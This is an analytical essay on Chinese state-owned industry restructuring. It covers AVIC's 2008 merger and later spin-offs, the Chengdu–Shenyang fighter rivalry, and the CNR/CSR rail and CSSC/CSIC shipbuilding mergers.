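Engines are the best argument for a full merger. Both groups had engine factories, so the government couldn't create a single engine company without moving some of them out of their group. The same was true of airborne systems. Helicopters are a poor argument, because AVIC II could have combined its helicopter factories by itself.

A senior AVIC executive told Perrett that the main tools were "specialization and commercialization". But the planners also left existing programmes where they were, even when they didn't fit. Harbin kept its small fixed-wing aircraft when it joined the helicopter company. Hongdu and Guizhou, the makers of the two competing trainers, were still in separate businesses, because Hongdu went to the defence division and Guizhou to general aviation.

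The regrouping was also still unsettled. On 27 November 2008, three weeks after the founding, Xi'an Aircraft International (2008), a listed AVIC subsidiary, published a notice correcting a newspaper report that it would soon receive the group's transport aircraft assets. The company said that AVIC intended to integrate its businesses by speciality but had no concrete plan or timetable.

AVIC wanted outside investors to pay for part of its expansion. It had 22 listed companies at the end of 2009, worth almost 150 billion yuan, and aimed to list 80% of its assets by 2012, according to Cheung. Officials even planned to sell shares in the defence division within about five years. *Organization and Structure of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC)* (Long, Corbett and Shats, 2024) lists that division as defunct by 2023, with Chengdu, Shenyang and Hongdu each directly under headquarters.

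Stock market listings gave the state a new way to judge its managers, since listed companies publish accounts and have a share price. These measures were still a poor substitute for a direct competitor, because the new businesses had even less in common than AVIC I and AVIC II had.

### COMAC and AECC leave

On the day COMAC opened, it took over the whole of the state's aircraft factory in Shanghai, which became its assembly centre, according to Shanghai Aircraft Manufacturing's company profile. COMAC also took over the ARJ21 and started work on a larger airliner, the C919, with up to 168 seats (Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat, 2014).

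The government chose COMAC's top managers from outside the aviation groups. COMAC's Party secretary, Zhang Qingwei, had run one of the two missile and space groups, and its general manager, Jin Zhuanglong, had been a deputy head of the same group before moving to COSTIND. AVIC's new head, Lin Zuoming, became only a vice-chairman of COMAC. These appointments probably made it harder for AVIC to treat the airliner as its own.

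There was also a commercial reason to keep the companies apart. AVIC's transport aircraft business wanted to make parts for Airbus and Boeing, and Perrett thought it crucial that the business was not tied exclusively to a company that hoped to compete with them.

The government next separated the engine business from AVIC. In October 2015, AVIC was preparing to combine three engine subsidiaries, according to AviTrader's *3 AVIC subsidiaries to merge in aircraft engine consolidation move* (2015). In 2016, eight years after the merger that had made this engine business possible, the government moved AVIC's engine companies into a new state group, the Aero Engine Corporation of China (AECC).

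Cheung had called engines one of the industry's biggest weaknesses in 2010, when China's J-10 and J-11 fighters still depended on Russian ones. Hu's article suggests this may have happened because planners tended to choose an aircraft before thinking about research on its engine, so the basic work was always late. A company that made only engines would have more reason to start early. This may have been part of the case for AECC, though both men wrote six years before it was founded.

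AVIC executives told Perrett in 2008 that all six of its businesses would eventually become independent, depending on how quickly they became efficient, and cited COMAC as an example. By 2023 only the engine business had left.

These separations didn't bring back the competition the government had talked about in 1999. AVIC sells parts to COMAC and needs engines from AECC, so the three are mostly suppliers and customers of one another. If an engine is late, the government has no second engine company to compare AECC with. Long and colleagues describe a policy of "sectorization", in which each state defence group concentrates on one industry. Under this policy, AVIC designs and builds virtually all of China's military aircraft.

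### AVIC's results after 2008

AVIC's revenue grew by an average of about 8% a year in dollars between 2009 and 2022. It was $28 billion in 2009, according to Cheung, and $40.8 billion in 2011, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation. Long and colleagues put it at 555 billion yuan, or about $78 billion, in 2022.

Profit grew more slowly than revenue, from $1.4 billion in 2009 to about $2.7 billion in 2022, so the profit margin fell from 5% to 3.4%. The two profit figures may treat tax differently, but they don't show that the merged company became more profitable for its size. In 2009 AVIC planned to reach 1 trillion yuan of revenue by 2017, but in 2022 it had only a little over half that. It had lost its engine companies by then, but they would have needed revenue of 445 billion yuan to close the gap.

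Much of the growth was unrelated to the merger. The industry had returned to profit in 2003, while it was still split between two companies, and set new records every year afterwards. AVIC then benefited from the government's response to the 2008 financial crisis, and Cheung reported that it had built up $49 billion in bank loans, far more than a year's revenue. In 2009 it joined the Fortune list of the world's 500 largest companies, partly because the two companies now reported as one.

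Company-wide revenue is also a poor measure of progress in aircraft. Defence brought in only 25% to 37% of AVIC's revenue in 2022. The rest came from civil aviation and a wide range of other businesses, including car parts, finance, hotels and shopping malls. In 2021 AVIC was still getting rid of some of them (Grevatt, 2021).

The aircraft are better evidence, but their dates do little to support the case for the merger. AVIC's best year for military exports was 2009, mainly because Pakistan bought 42 FC-1s (which it calls JF-17s), a fighter Chengdu had been developing well before the merger. The J-20 stealth fighter first flew in 2011, which was a surprise because Cheung had argued the year before that China was unlikely to make the necessary breakthroughs within a decade. But a stealth fighter takes much longer than two or three years to develop, so the work must have started under AVIC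 I.

The airliners were late under both arrangements. In 2003 AVIC I planned to deliver the first ARJ21 at the end of 2007, but *Ready for Takeoff*, a 2011 RAND study by Cliff, Ohlandt and Yang, still forecast the first deliveries for 2011. COMAC planned the C919's first flight for 2014, but it took place in 2017.

Foreign technology makes the merger's effect even harder to isolate. Cheung reported that only 10% of the ARJ21's content would be Chinese and that the target for the C919 was 30%. Cliff and colleagues credited the industry's progress to government support and its growing work with foreign firms, and said the foreign contribution was hard to quantify. Mulvenon and Tyroler-Cooper attributed the wider defence industry's improvement to larger weapons budgets, commercial technology, access to foreign production networks and the reforms that began in 1998. They wrote less than a year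 after the merger, which was too recent to explain much of that improvement.

A fair test of whether the merger helped aviation would need a similar industry that stayed divided. Shipbuilding still had two groups in 2009, and Mulvenon and Tyroler-Cooper ranked it among the sectors that had improved most, so an industry could advance quickly without a merger. But shipbuilding had also been selling to foreign customers for decades, so we can't tell from this comparison whether merging helped aviation.

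For at least its first two years, the merger also left in place the duplication that officials complained about. In 2010 Cheung counted more than 130 large and medium-sized factories and research institutes, many with the same capabilities, and found that rivalry, local protectionism and distance kept them from cooperating. Hu wrote that year that similar organisations still spread staff and money thinly and shut each other out. He proposed combining them into research groups that crossed regional boundaries, much as officials had promised in 2008 to do with the factories.

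## Rival fighter designers inside the merged company

The sharpest rivalry in Chinese aviation was between the two fighter makers, Chengdu and Shenyang, which the government never separated. Both belonged to AVIC I after 1999 and to the single AVIC after the 2008 merger. They competed for air force orders before the merger and for navy orders after it.

The Chinese military says little about how it chooses a fighter. Outsiders have reconstructed these contests from a few official statements, many anonymous sources, and photographs taken from outside the factory airfields.

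### How Shenyang acquired a rival

Before the J-10, Shenyang had designed all of China's major fighters, according to *China's Fighter Aircraft Development*, a history from IDSA, an Indian defence research institute. The Chengdu design institute began in 1970 as a Shenyang team that the government moved inland, along with the J-9 fighter it was designing, under a programme to protect defence factories from foreign attack. Competition between the two fighter designers was therefore a by-product of that programme.

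Shenyang started work on a light single-engine fighter, the J-13, in 1971 and gave it up in the early 1990s, when Chengdu's J-10 was going ahead instead. Perrett and Trimble (2018), in *Avic's J-31 Fighter Is a Winner After All*, count the J-10 contest as the first of two air force competitions in a row that Shenyang lost. But Shenyang went on to develop a family of fighters from the Russian Su-27s that it assembled under licence.

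### Two designs for one stealth fighter

The second competition was for a heavy twin-engine stealth fighter to match the American F-22. Both institutes had been working on their own designs since the early 1990s, according to *Fighters II*, a page on the specialist blog Chinese Military Aviation.

The air force was the customer. Cheung (2011), in *The J-20 Fighter Aircraft and the State of China's Defense Science, Technology*, explains that the reforms of the late 1990s had given the air force the lead in setting requirements and in overseeing and evaluating development. It could therefore judge two proposals against its own requirements.

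An early version of that list is public. The Diplomat's *What a 19-Year-Old Study Tells Us About China's J-20* (2022) discusses a planning paper dated 2003, which someone photographed and posted on a Chinese military forum in 2016. The paper, which drew on military and industry advice, compared a light single-engine fighter with a heavy twin-engine one and recommended the heavy one. Its author, Gu Songfen, had been chief designer at the Shenyang institute, so it is unlikely that anyone wrote the requirement to suit Chengdu.

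Chengdu's proposal placed small control surfaces called canards ahead of the main wing, a layout that its designer Song Wencong had described in a 2001 paper. Chengdu had used canards on the J-9 and the J-10. Much less is public about Shenyang's proposal.

In August 2008 Chengdu's institute reportedly became the main contractor and Shenyang's the sub-contractor. This date comes from Chinese Military Aviation, not an official announcement. If the date is right, the air force made its choice three months before the merged AVIC opened, and the whole contest took place inside AVIC I.

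Shenyang lost the competition but kept a share of the work through the sub-contract. This probably suited the air force too, because a second team of engineers would learn how the new fighter worked.

Chengdu's aircraft, the J-20, first flew in January 2011, 29 months after the reported decision. That is too short a time to design a stealth fighter from scratch, so Chengdu must have done much of the work while the contest was still open. The air force seems to have compared two designs and then paid to build one, which is roughly how a contest between parallel teams should save money.

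The J-20 also arrived earlier than Gu's 2003 paper forecast. The paper projected that flight tests would begin in about 2013 and the first six aircraft would arrive in 2020, but the first six arrived in 2016. The competition doesn't explain this very well. The paper had full development starting in 2006 or 2007, so if the air force chose Chengdu in August 2008, the programme was slightly late when the contest ended and got ahead of schedule afterwards. A planner in 2003 also had good reason to forecast cautiously.

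The engine intended for the J-20 was late. Gu had warned in his paper that this might happen, and suggested using another engine for the early aircraft. He expected small-batch deliveries of the intended engine to begin in 2021, but it was still in testing in early 2022. The first production J-20s flew with Russian engines, and later ones with an older Chinese design.

### A stealth fighter without a customer

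Shenyang still built a stealth fighter after its proposal lost. The FC-31, which many analysts called the J-31, first flew on 31 October 2012, less than two years after the J-20. It was considerably smaller than the J-20, so it wasn't simply that proposal renamed.

AVIC officials said that the FC-31 was developed entirely with company funds and had no military sponsor, according to *China Fifth-gen Fighters May Still Not Match Up*, an article in the aviation trade magazine AIN. They presented it as an aircraft for export, while the J-20 was only for the Chinese military. The air force may have helped to pay for the FC-31 indirectly, through the prices of other aircraft, but if the officials were right, no part of the military had asked for it.

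In 2008, officials justified the merger partly by complaining about redundant projects. Four years later, the merged company flew a second stealth fighter, the FC-31, which no customer had ordered. AVIC's headquarters must at least have tolerated the project, since the FC-31 appeared at China's main air show in 2014, two years before the J-20 did.

Shenyang could keep trying because other aircraft kept its factory busy. Erickson and Collins (2012), in *Taking Off*, counted four major fighters in development there when the FC-31 first flew. The other three were the J-11B, the two-seat J-16 and the carrier-based J-15, all from the Su-27 family. The FC-31 gave Shenyang's designers practice with a stealth aircraft of their own that they could offer to the next customer.

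Erickson and Collins thought China might be moving towards a system in which centres in Shenyang, Xi'an and Chengdu compete for the biggest projects. They argued that this would make the industry more efficient, improve the chances of a breakthrough and reduce the risk that a single failure would stop a programme. They added that it was not yet clear whether the two stealth fighters were competitors or meant to complement each other.

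The air force had probably already turned down the smaller fighter. Perrett and Trimble think Shenyang offered it between 2008 and 2010, and that the air force preferred to spend its money on the J-10, which was less advanced but available. Most fighter squadrons were still flying obsolete aircraft.

### The navy's new carrier fighter

The navy gave Shenyang another chance. Its carriers already flew Shenyang's J-15, but the aircraft was too heavy. With full fuel tanks, the J-15 could take off with only 20% of its weapons load, according to AIN's 2024 article *China's Fighter Aspirations Soar on the Wings of the Dragon*. It also reportedly had unstable flight controls, which are especially dangerous when landing on a ship. In July 2018 Zhang Honghe, deputy head of the air force, told the South China Morning Post that a new fighter would replace the J-15.

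That November an unnamed official source told Perrett and Trimble that the J-31 was now in development under a government contract and would serve with the navy, and that the air force wanted it too. Perrett and Trimble think the air force, which had found the aircraft too expensive to develop, changed its mind because the navy was willing to pay for full-scale development.

Chengdu wanted the navy's order as well. In 2019 military sources told Chan that the company was working on a shorter J-20 for carriers and that the navy had not yet decided (*China's engineers in race to build best stealth jet*). The next year Yang Wei, the J-20's chief designer, published a journal article about the American ideas behind his aircraft. Observers quoted by Chan interpreted this as an attempt to promote the naval J-20 over the FC-31, whose design they traced to older Soviet thinking (*China's J-20 carrier-based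 jet fighter influenced by US*).

The anonymous sources contradicted one another. Perrett and Trimble's source said in 2018 that the J-31 already had a contract for naval service, while Chan's sources said in 2019 that the choice was far from settled. In August 2019 a Chinese military source said that the Central Military Commission favoured the J-20. The National Interest's *See This Picture?* (2019) suggested that the competition might be over.

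The navy chose Shenyang. The J-35, a carrier version of the FC-31, first flew in October 2021, and in September 2025 state media announced that it had joined the fleet. Later that month the navy announced that the J-35 could operate from carriers with catapults. Perrett and Trimble's source had been right about the winner. The 2019 sources may have described a contest that was still open, or they may have been supporters of Chengdu, so their reports are weak evidence of what the navy or the Commission was thinking.

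The navy's reasons are also unofficial, but physical requirements probably had a large influence on its choice. A carrier fighter has to fly slowly to land safely. Perrett and Trimble thought the J-20 was an unlikely candidate because it appeared to be heavy for the size of its wings, which raises the speed needed to stay in the air. The J-10 was unsuitable because it had only one engine, and an engine failure at sea is especially dangerous. Shenyang had a more suitable aircraft only because it had continued its own fighter work after the air force chose Chengdu.

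Losing the navy's order did Chengdu little harm because it was already building the J-20 for the air force. Outside estimates put J-20 production at about 500 by mid-2026. Shenyang gained a second customer when the air force took the J-35A, a land-based version of the navy's fighter. The air force showed the J-35A publicly in November 2024 and now flies stealth fighters from both companies.

### The J-11D and the air force's budget

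Chengdu and Shenyang also competed for money when their aircraft did different jobs. Shenyang's J-11D, a thoroughly modernised member of the Su-27 family, had no direct counterpart at Chengdu, but the air force had to pay to develop both the J-11D and Chengdu's J-20.

Johnson's *J-11D and J-20 programmes vying for supremacy, Chinese sources indicate* cites unnamed Chinese industry sources who said the J-11D had seemed likely to be cancelled, partly because of the combined cost of finishing the J-11D and J-20. Johnson has better evidence that the J-11D had survived. The state flight test centre's 60th-anniversary film showed the aircraft and described it as one of the latest to pass state testing. The sources took this as a sign that production would go ahead.

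The film is official evidence that the J-11D had passed its tests, but not that anyone had ordered it. Only the industry sources say that the aircraft competed with the J-20 for money, and they may have had an interest in the outcome. Their claim is still plausible, because every air force has to divide its budget between new designs and improvements to old ones.

Shenyang still had plenty of work after losing the main competition to Chengdu's J-20 in 2008, whatever happened to the J-11D. By 2026 it had built between 470 and 500 J-16s for the air force, according to outside estimates. Chengdu had built about as many J-20s.

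### Two tailless aircraft in December 2024

On 26 December 2024, photographs and videos of two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft appeared online. Observers had seen one at Chengdu and the other at Shenyang, and attributed the designs to the companies in those cities. Chengdu's is large and has three engines, while Shenyang's is smaller and has two.

Analysts call the Chengdu and Shenyang aircraft the J-36 and the J-50, but these names are not official. The "36" comes from a serial number on the Chengdu aircraft that fits the air force's numbering system, which also suggests that the air force is its customer. The Shenyang aircraft's customer is less certain. The Strategist's *China's other new combat aircraft* (2025) pointed to signs that it could operate from carriers, but noted that the air force might use it too.

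By July 2026 photographers had apparently found a fifth J-36 prototype, with modified air intakes and engine nozzles. *Доработан китайский самолет шестого поколения J-36* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, described continuing experiments with different nozzles and said reports of small-scale production were unconfirmed. Trevithick (2026), in *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights*, found further design changes in video from September. A video apparently from the air force also hinted at the J-36 that summer, according to Δημητράτος (2026), in *J-36*. If genuine, it was closer to an official acknowledgement than photographs taken from outside an airfield.

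Observers have confirmed only two prototypes of the Shenyang aircraft. This might mean that Chengdu is ahead, but the count depends on which aircraft fly where people can photograph them. The count is even weaker evidence of which company's design the military prefers.

These two aircraft may not be competing. They may have come from separate orders, one for a large aircraft and one for a smaller fighter. Or Shenyang may have lost an earlier contest for the main order, which outsiders never saw, and again developed something smaller. Neither company has visibly lost yet, and both have a new aircraft in testing.

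### A planned division of labour?

Several analysts think the government planned for the two companies to build different kinds of fighter. *Does China's J-20 Rival Other Stealth Fighters?*, from the American research organisation CSIS, suggests that the J-20 and FC-31 may have been designed to work together like the F-22 and F-35, an arrangement in which an air force supplements some large, expensive fighters with smaller ones. Bai Wei, a former deputy editor of the magazine Aviation World, took a similar view in 2012. The Strategist's article applies the idea to the aircraft of December 2024, calling the Shenyang design "a complementary part of China's future air combat system".

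The evidence points in both directions.

| Event | If the companies were rivals | If the state had planned their roles |
|---|---|---|
| Both worked on a heavy stealth fighter before 2008 | Expected | Hard to explain |
| Shenyang became a sub-contractor on the J-20 | Possible, as a consolation | Expected |
| AVIC developed the FC-31 without a military sponsor | Expected | Hard to explain |
| Chengdu worked on a naval J-20 | Expected | Hard to explain |
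| The air force bought the J-35A as well as the J-20 | Possible | Expected |
| The new aircraft of 2024 differed in size | Possible | Expected |

The FC-31's funding is the biggest problem for the idea that the aircraft was planned from the beginning as a smaller partner for the J-20. Under such a plan, the air force would have had every reason to pay for it. Instead, the air force appears to have refused the aircraft and joined the programme about a decade later, when the navy was paying. This argument depends on AVIC officials having told the truth about the funding. They were trying to sell the FC-31 abroad and might have had reasons to hide its military connections.

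The two companies also swapped specialities. In 1999 Shenyang built the heavy twin-engine fighters and Chengdu the light single-engine ones. Since 2008 Chengdu's new fighters have been larger than Shenyang's. A government with a fixed plan would have had little reason to make this swap, but it makes sense if Chengdu won a competition for the heavy fighter, the J-20, and Shenyang then looked for a gap that the J-20 didn't fill.

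The case that officials planned the division of work is stronger for recent years. The purchase of both stealth fighters is official, whereas reports of a naval J-20 come mostly from anonymous sources. Once the military had two good designs of different sizes, it could give each its own role. The companies probably competed first, and the military divided the work between them afterwards. Even if officials assigned the 2024 aircraft to the two companies without a contest, the earlier contests would have determined which kind of fighter each company had experience with.

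### One owner and two customers

Chengdu and Shenyang show that putting two design teams under one owner does not by itself end their rivalry. AVIC receives the revenue whichever team wins an order, but the losing engineers don't get to build their aircraft, and their managers have less to show for their work. The reforms of the late 1990s had also given large enterprises such as Chengdu considerable autonomy, according to Cheung. The 2008 merger left both companies and their design institutes in place.

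We can't tell from this whether common ownership weakened the rivalry, because the two companies have belonged to the same organisation throughout. As independent firms, they might have competed harder, but Shenyang might also have gone out of business after losing twice, or been less willing to help build the winner's aircraft.

The navy helped keep the rivalry going, though it did not start it. Shenyang flew the FC-31 six years before the first report of a naval contract, and orders for older designs supported the company in the meantime. But without the navy, its designers might have waited many years for another new fighter to design. The air force reportedly chose the J-20 in 2008, and the next generation of aircraft did not appear until 2024. The naval contract came about halfway between the two.

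The navy was not fully independent of the air force as a customer, because both answer to the Central Military Commission. If the Commission had insisted on the J-20 for the carriers, as the anonymous source predicted in 2019, Chengdu would have sold its stealth fighter to both services, and Shenyang would have been left trying to sell the FC-31 abroad.

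## Other state industries that were divided and merged again

AVIC I and AVIC II made few of the same products, so their merger in 2008 ended little competition. The government split its state trainmaker into CNR and CSR in 2000. The two companies made nearly all the same products and competed hard for foreign orders until the government merged them in 2015 to form CRRC. It also separated the shipbuilding groups CSSC and CSIC in 1999 and merged them in 2019.

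### Two trainmakers and one buyer

The Ministry of Railways divided its trainmaking company into a northern group, CNR, and a southern one, CSR. *Rail convergence goes on fast track* (Zhong, 2014) reports that the two split 40 train factories, parts plants and research institutes equally by location. The legal division followed in 2002, according to CSR's share prospectus. The ministry regulated the industry and set its technical standards, and the railway bureaus under it usually signed the contracts, but it owned no part of CSR, which belonged to SASAC.

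At first, CNR and CSR each had their own region and competed mainly as neighbours. Both later expanded across the country, and the regional division had disappeared by the time they merged, according to PYMNTS's *China regulator approves CNR CSR merger*.

The ministry benefited greatly from this domestic rivalry. In *When China's Industrial Policy Works*, Chen and Tang (2025) compare high-speed rail, which caught up with the world's best within about a decade, with petrol cars, which did not. They argue that rail succeeded because it had a "pilot agency", a single body strong enough to coordinate everyone else.

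In 2005 the ministry made itself the only buyer by taking purchasing away from the regional railway bureaus. It also ruled that only joint ventures with Chinese companies could supply high-speed trains. If the Chinese partner failed to learn the technology, the ministry would not pay. Foreign manufacturers competed for the orders, and the Chinese side bargained the price of a train down from 350 million yuan to 250 million and the technology fee from €390 million to €80 million.

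The ministry then limited domestic competition to three factories: Qingdao Sifang, owned by CSR, and Changchun and Tangshan, both owned by CNR. The factories had to meet technical targets at a competitive price to win orders, but the ministry more or less guaranteed them a profit margin of about 15%, which paid for research. Sifang had imported a design for a 200 km/h train. To compete with Changchun, it had to develop its own train that could exceed 300 km/h.

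No agency had this kind of control over the car industry. Local governments ignored Beijing's plan to concentrate production in a few companies, and the city of Wuhu secretly founded a new carmaker, Chery. China had roughly 120 carmakers between 1994 and 2014. They bid against one another for foreign technology, which strengthened the foreign companies' position. Most were too small to pay for much research, and in 2001, 60% of the carmakers made fewer than 5,000 vehicles.

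Chen and Tang conclude that a strong pilot agency is necessary for this kind of success, but two cases can't prove that. A car ministry could never have controlled demand in the same way, because railways naturally have one big customer and cars have millions. The paper also lists China's leading global companies, and one of them is BYD, an electric carmaker that came out of the same crowded car industry. Having a single buyer isn't enough either. The Chinese military was the only domestic customer for combat aircraft, and aviation still lagged behind missiles and ships in 2005. But the military couldn't make Western fighter manufacturers compete to hand over their designs.

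### Undercutting each other in Argentina

CNR and CSR had no such buyer to manage their rivalry abroad. In 2011 they fought a price war over a Turkish contract and lost the contract to a South Korean company, as Goh reported for Reuters in 2014.

The best-documented dispute began in January 2013, when CSR sold Argentina 409 railway cars for $514 million, or about $1.26 million each (Zhou, 2013, *Argentina buys trains from CSR*). CNR was already selling trains there with another state company, CITIC Construction, and the two complained to the Chinese trade chamber for machinery exports.

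The chamber called all three companies to a meeting in Beijing on 22 February. According to *China CNR Accused Domestic Archrival CSR of Low-Price Competition in Argentina*, a trade news report, CNR argued that such prices would hurt every Chinese trainmaker's exports. CITIC said it had spent about ten years establishing a reasonable price level in Argentina, and the Argentines now wanted to renegotiate signed contracts. CSR replied that it would still make a profit. At the end of March the chamber ordered CSR to leave the Argentine market for a year.

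CSR signed another Argentine contract on 23 May, worth 2.26 billion yuan. This was probably the order for 300 cars that *Argentina takes delivery of rolling stock from CSR* (Gonzalez, 2015) valued at $354 million, or about $1.18 million a car, 6% less than in January. Either the chamber had backed down or CSR had ignored it. The Ministry of Railways, the one customer able to discipline the two trainmakers, had also criticised them publicly, but the government abolished it that year.

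The trade report doesn't give the price CNR wanted, but the prices charged by CNR's partner, CITIC, did fall. Argentina's federal government agreed in 2008 to pay CITIC nearly $2 million for each subway car, and in 2013 the city of Buenos Aires paid $414,000 less per car, according to the Argentine news site El Auditor. AidData, which tracks Chinese overseas lending, lists CNR as a partner in the earlier deal. Subway cars and commuter trains aren't directly comparable, and CSR may not have caused the whole reduction of about a fifth.

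A state that owns both companies has more reason to worry about a price war abroad than one at home. Suppose competition takes $100,000 off the price of each of 409 rail cars. If the Chinese state railway is buying, the trainmaker loses $40.9 million and the railway saves the same amount, so the state loses nothing overall, but if Argentina is buying, the Chinese state loses the full $40.9 million. The discount might still be worthwhile if it beat a foreign bidder, but Zhong reported that the two companies could usually undercut foreign competitors fairly easily and then had to cut prices further to beat each other.

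### A merger of equals

In September 2014, Caixin's *SASAC Mulls Merging Country's Two Train Makers* reported that the State Council had basically decided to merge CNR and CSR, although the companies had not started talks. Both companies dismissed the report but suspended trading in their shares the next month. The *Joint Announcement* by CSR and CNR dates their merger agreement to 30 December. The merged company, CRRC, opened on 1 June 2015 with 175,700 employees and more than 90% of the Chinese market, according to Competition Policy International's *China*.

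Neither CNR nor CSR needed a rescue. In 2013 CNR had revenue of 97.2 billion yuan and CSR 97.9 billion, and their profits were almost identical. Beijing Review (2014), a state magazine, cited Li Jin of a state enterprise reform association, who said that in most state mergers a strong company takes over a failing one, while these two were "neck and neck". The magazine said the merger was meant to end the infighting and make Chinese trainmakers more influential abroad.

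A Barclays analyst thought a merger could raise profits by 14%, partly by removing price competition and partly by cutting research costs. Customers would lose from the reduced competition but might gain from the lower costs. *Railroaded?* (Viard 2014) used share prices to try to find out which effect was more important. Foreign competitors' shares should rise on news of the merger if it was going to raise train prices, which would benefit them, and fall if it was going to make CRRC more efficient.

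On the day the plan became public, shares in Alstom, Siemens and Bombardier rose by an average of 0.86%, while their home stock markets rose by 0.72%. More careful tests over three and five days also found no significant effect. All three companies made many other products, and some investors may have known about the plan beforehand, so these results don't rule out a substantial effect on the train business. Viard also looked at a Hong Kong share price for China Railway Corporation, the trainmakers' main customer. But that company was wholly state-owned and had no listed shares, so he probably used the share price of a construction company with a similar name.

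According to Viard, the managers of CNR, CSR and China Railway Corporation all reportedly opposed the merger. China Railway Corporation had reason to object because the two suppliers would no longer compete for its orders. Customers who could also buy from foreign suppliers had less reason to worry. Singapore's regulator, in *CCS Clears Proposed Merger between China CNR Corporation Limited and CSR Corporation* (2015), found that the merger would not substantially reduce competition to supply the city's metro trains.

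### Competition inside CRRC

CRRC's factories continued to undercut one another after the merger. In December 2016 the company punished its Zhuzhou subsidiary for bidding at a loss abroad and breaking promises, as Caixin's *China Rail Giant Punishes Unit for Global Misconduct* (2016) reported. An internal memo listed five cases since 2015. Headquarters could now discipline an offender, which the trade chamber apparently couldn't do in Argentina, but the merger hadn't changed what Zhuzhou's managers wanted.

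The freight business had similar trouble. Three years after the merger, CRRC combined freight subsidiaries in five regions because of duplication and excessive competition within the group, according to Caixin's *Quick Take* (2018).

The old division between CNR and CSR can still be seen in domestic train orders. In December 2025 the state railway's purchasing company, 国铁物资有限公司, ordered 1.35 billion yuan of trains from a consortium of CRRC's Zhuzhou and Nanjing Puzhen factories, both formerly part of CSR (*时速160公里复兴号动力集中动车组（长编组）采购项目中标结果公告*, 2025). In June 2026 it ordered 1.93 billion yuan of similar trains from a consortium of the Dalian and Tangshan factories, both formerly part of CNR (*2026年第一批时速160公里复兴号动力集中动车组采购项目中标结果公告*, 2026). The notices list only the winners, so they don't show whether the two consortia competed for both orders or took turns.

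The merger's effect on export prices is unclear. In 2018 CRRC sold Argentina another 200 cars for $278 million, or about $1.39 million each, 18% more per car than CSR had charged for the previous 300. But the sale was hardly competitive, because the new cars had to work with the old ones and Ministerio de Transporte's *Resolución 1382-E/2017* (2017) required them to come from Sifang. The price also covered spare parts.

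CRRC still bid very low against foreign companies. In October 2014, before the merger, CNR won a Boston subway contract with a bid of $567 million for at least 284 cars, a little over half Bombardier's price, according to ChinaTravelNews. In 2017 CRRC won a Montreal order with a bid about half of Bombardier's, according to Caixin's *CRRC Wins Train Supply Deal in Montreal* (2017). Rivalry between CNR and CSR can't explain the Montreal price, because Bombardier was the only other bidder.

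CRRC's exports did not surge immediately after the merger either. The French research organisation Institut Montaigne found that in the first three quarters of 2018 CRRC signed only 20% of the foreign contracts it had planned for the year. Other Chinese railway companies were also struggling abroad, so the merger may not have been the cause.

### Shipbuilding's slower reunion

The government divided shipbuilding in 1999 and gave the state yards in northern China, including Dalian and Bohai, to a new group, CSIC. According to The Maritime Executive's *CSSC and CSIC Pause Trading as Shipbuilding Mega-Merger Nears Finale* (2025), the division created new competition in the industry.

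Both groups grew quickly. In 2004 CSSC's output rose by 65% to nearly 3.6 million tons and CSIC's by 30% to 2.14 million, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Defense Industrial Reform and the Navy*. Strong demand for ships explains much of this growth. Chinese yards were still 5 to 20 times less efficient and profitable than those in Japan and South Korea.

In July 2019 the two groups confirmed that they would merge, calling the plan a "strategic restructuring" and giving no timetable. Together they had about $120 billion in assets and 240,000 employees, according to Janes' *Chinese shipbuilders announce huge merger*, and they dominated Chinese naval shipbuilding. World demand for new ships had been weak for much of the decade since the financial crisis. South Korea's largest shipbuilder had agreed earlier that year to take over one of its main competitors, so Beijing may have wanted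 a company of similar size.

For several years the merger mostly affected ownership. CSIC kept its brand and management structure under the new parent, according to WorldPorts' *After Six Years, CSSC Completes its Megamerger With CSIC*. Each old group's main shipbuilding company also remained separately listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. The two listed companies announced a merger by share swap in September 2024 and completed it in 2025. Baird Maritime's *China State Shipbuilding Corporation wraps up merger with CSIC* put the combined company's assets at more than 400 billion yuan.

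The reasons for this second merger are better documented. The company hoped to integrate its shipyards, get better terms from suppliers and "regulate competition within the same industry". The last phrase refers to Chinese stock market rules that discourage a parent from controlling listed companies that compete with each other. So once the state had put both groups under one parent, it had a legal reason to merge their listed companies too.

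Demand was no longer weak by then. The merged company had orders for more than 530 vessels, about 17% of the world market, according to Marine Link's *Top Chinese Yards Finalize Merger* (2025). Yicai's *China CSSC to build 10 Massive Oil Tankers for CMES* (2026) reported that Dalian, once CSIC's best-known yard and now wholly owned by the listed company, won an order in March 2026 for ten large oil tankers worth about 8.6 billion yuan.

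### What studies of patents can measure

Research on Chinese acquisitions gives only indirect evidence about these mergers. Wu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *The impact of mergers and acquisitions on technological innovation in state-owned enterprises*, examined acquisitions by listed state companies between 2007 and 2019. They matched companies that made acquisitions with similar ones that did not, then compared how patent applications changed in each group. If applications rise by 12 a year among the buyers and by 8 among the others, this method attributes the difference of 4 to the acquisitions. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

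Researchers found that acquisitions generally increased patent applications, but significantly less when a state company bought another state company than when it bought a private one. They think the main reason is that private shareholders improved how the companies made decisions. A merger of two state groups brings in no new private owner, so it would miss most of that benefit.

Bai and Zhang, in *Research on the impact of enterprise mergers and acquisitions on technological innovation*, used a similar method for listed companies of all kinds from 2007 to 2020 and also found a lasting increase in innovation. However, the 1,545 acquisitions that 697 listed Chinese manufacturers made between 2000 and 2012 had no significant overall effect on their patents.

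In most of these deals a company chose what to buy, but the State Council made the choice for CNR and CSR. The method also needs similar companies that did not merge, but CRRC took over more than 90% of its industry. A researcher could compare CRRC with foreign trainmakers or with other Chinese machinery companies, but neither had the same customers. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because two competing teams may patent similar inventions, while a merged company may patent only one.

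### The pairs that stayed apart

The government has not reunited every industry it divided. The two space and missile groups, CASC and CASIC, were still separate in 2025, and so were the oil companies CNPC and Sinopec and the three main telephone carriers. Governments seldom explain why they leave companies alone, so the likely reasons have to be inferred from how each industry works.

CASC makes most of China's large space rockets and CASIC concentrates on smaller missiles, so a merger would remove less duplication than their similar names suggest. Where their products overlap, the military has a second supplier and can compare the two.

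CNPC and Sinopec each produce oil, refine it and sell fuel. CNPC has historically been stronger in the north and west, and Sinopec in the south and east. A merger would give one company control of most of the country's filling stations. To reduce duplication without merging them, the government set up a separate company in 2019 to take over their main pipelines.

The state did something similar with the telephone carriers, which pooled their masts in a shared company in 2014. In 2008 it had merged six carriers into three, partly to create stronger competitors for China Mobile. The carriers sell mostly to Chinese households and businesses, which benefit when prices fall. The state can also moderate the rivalry by moving chairmen from one carrier to another.

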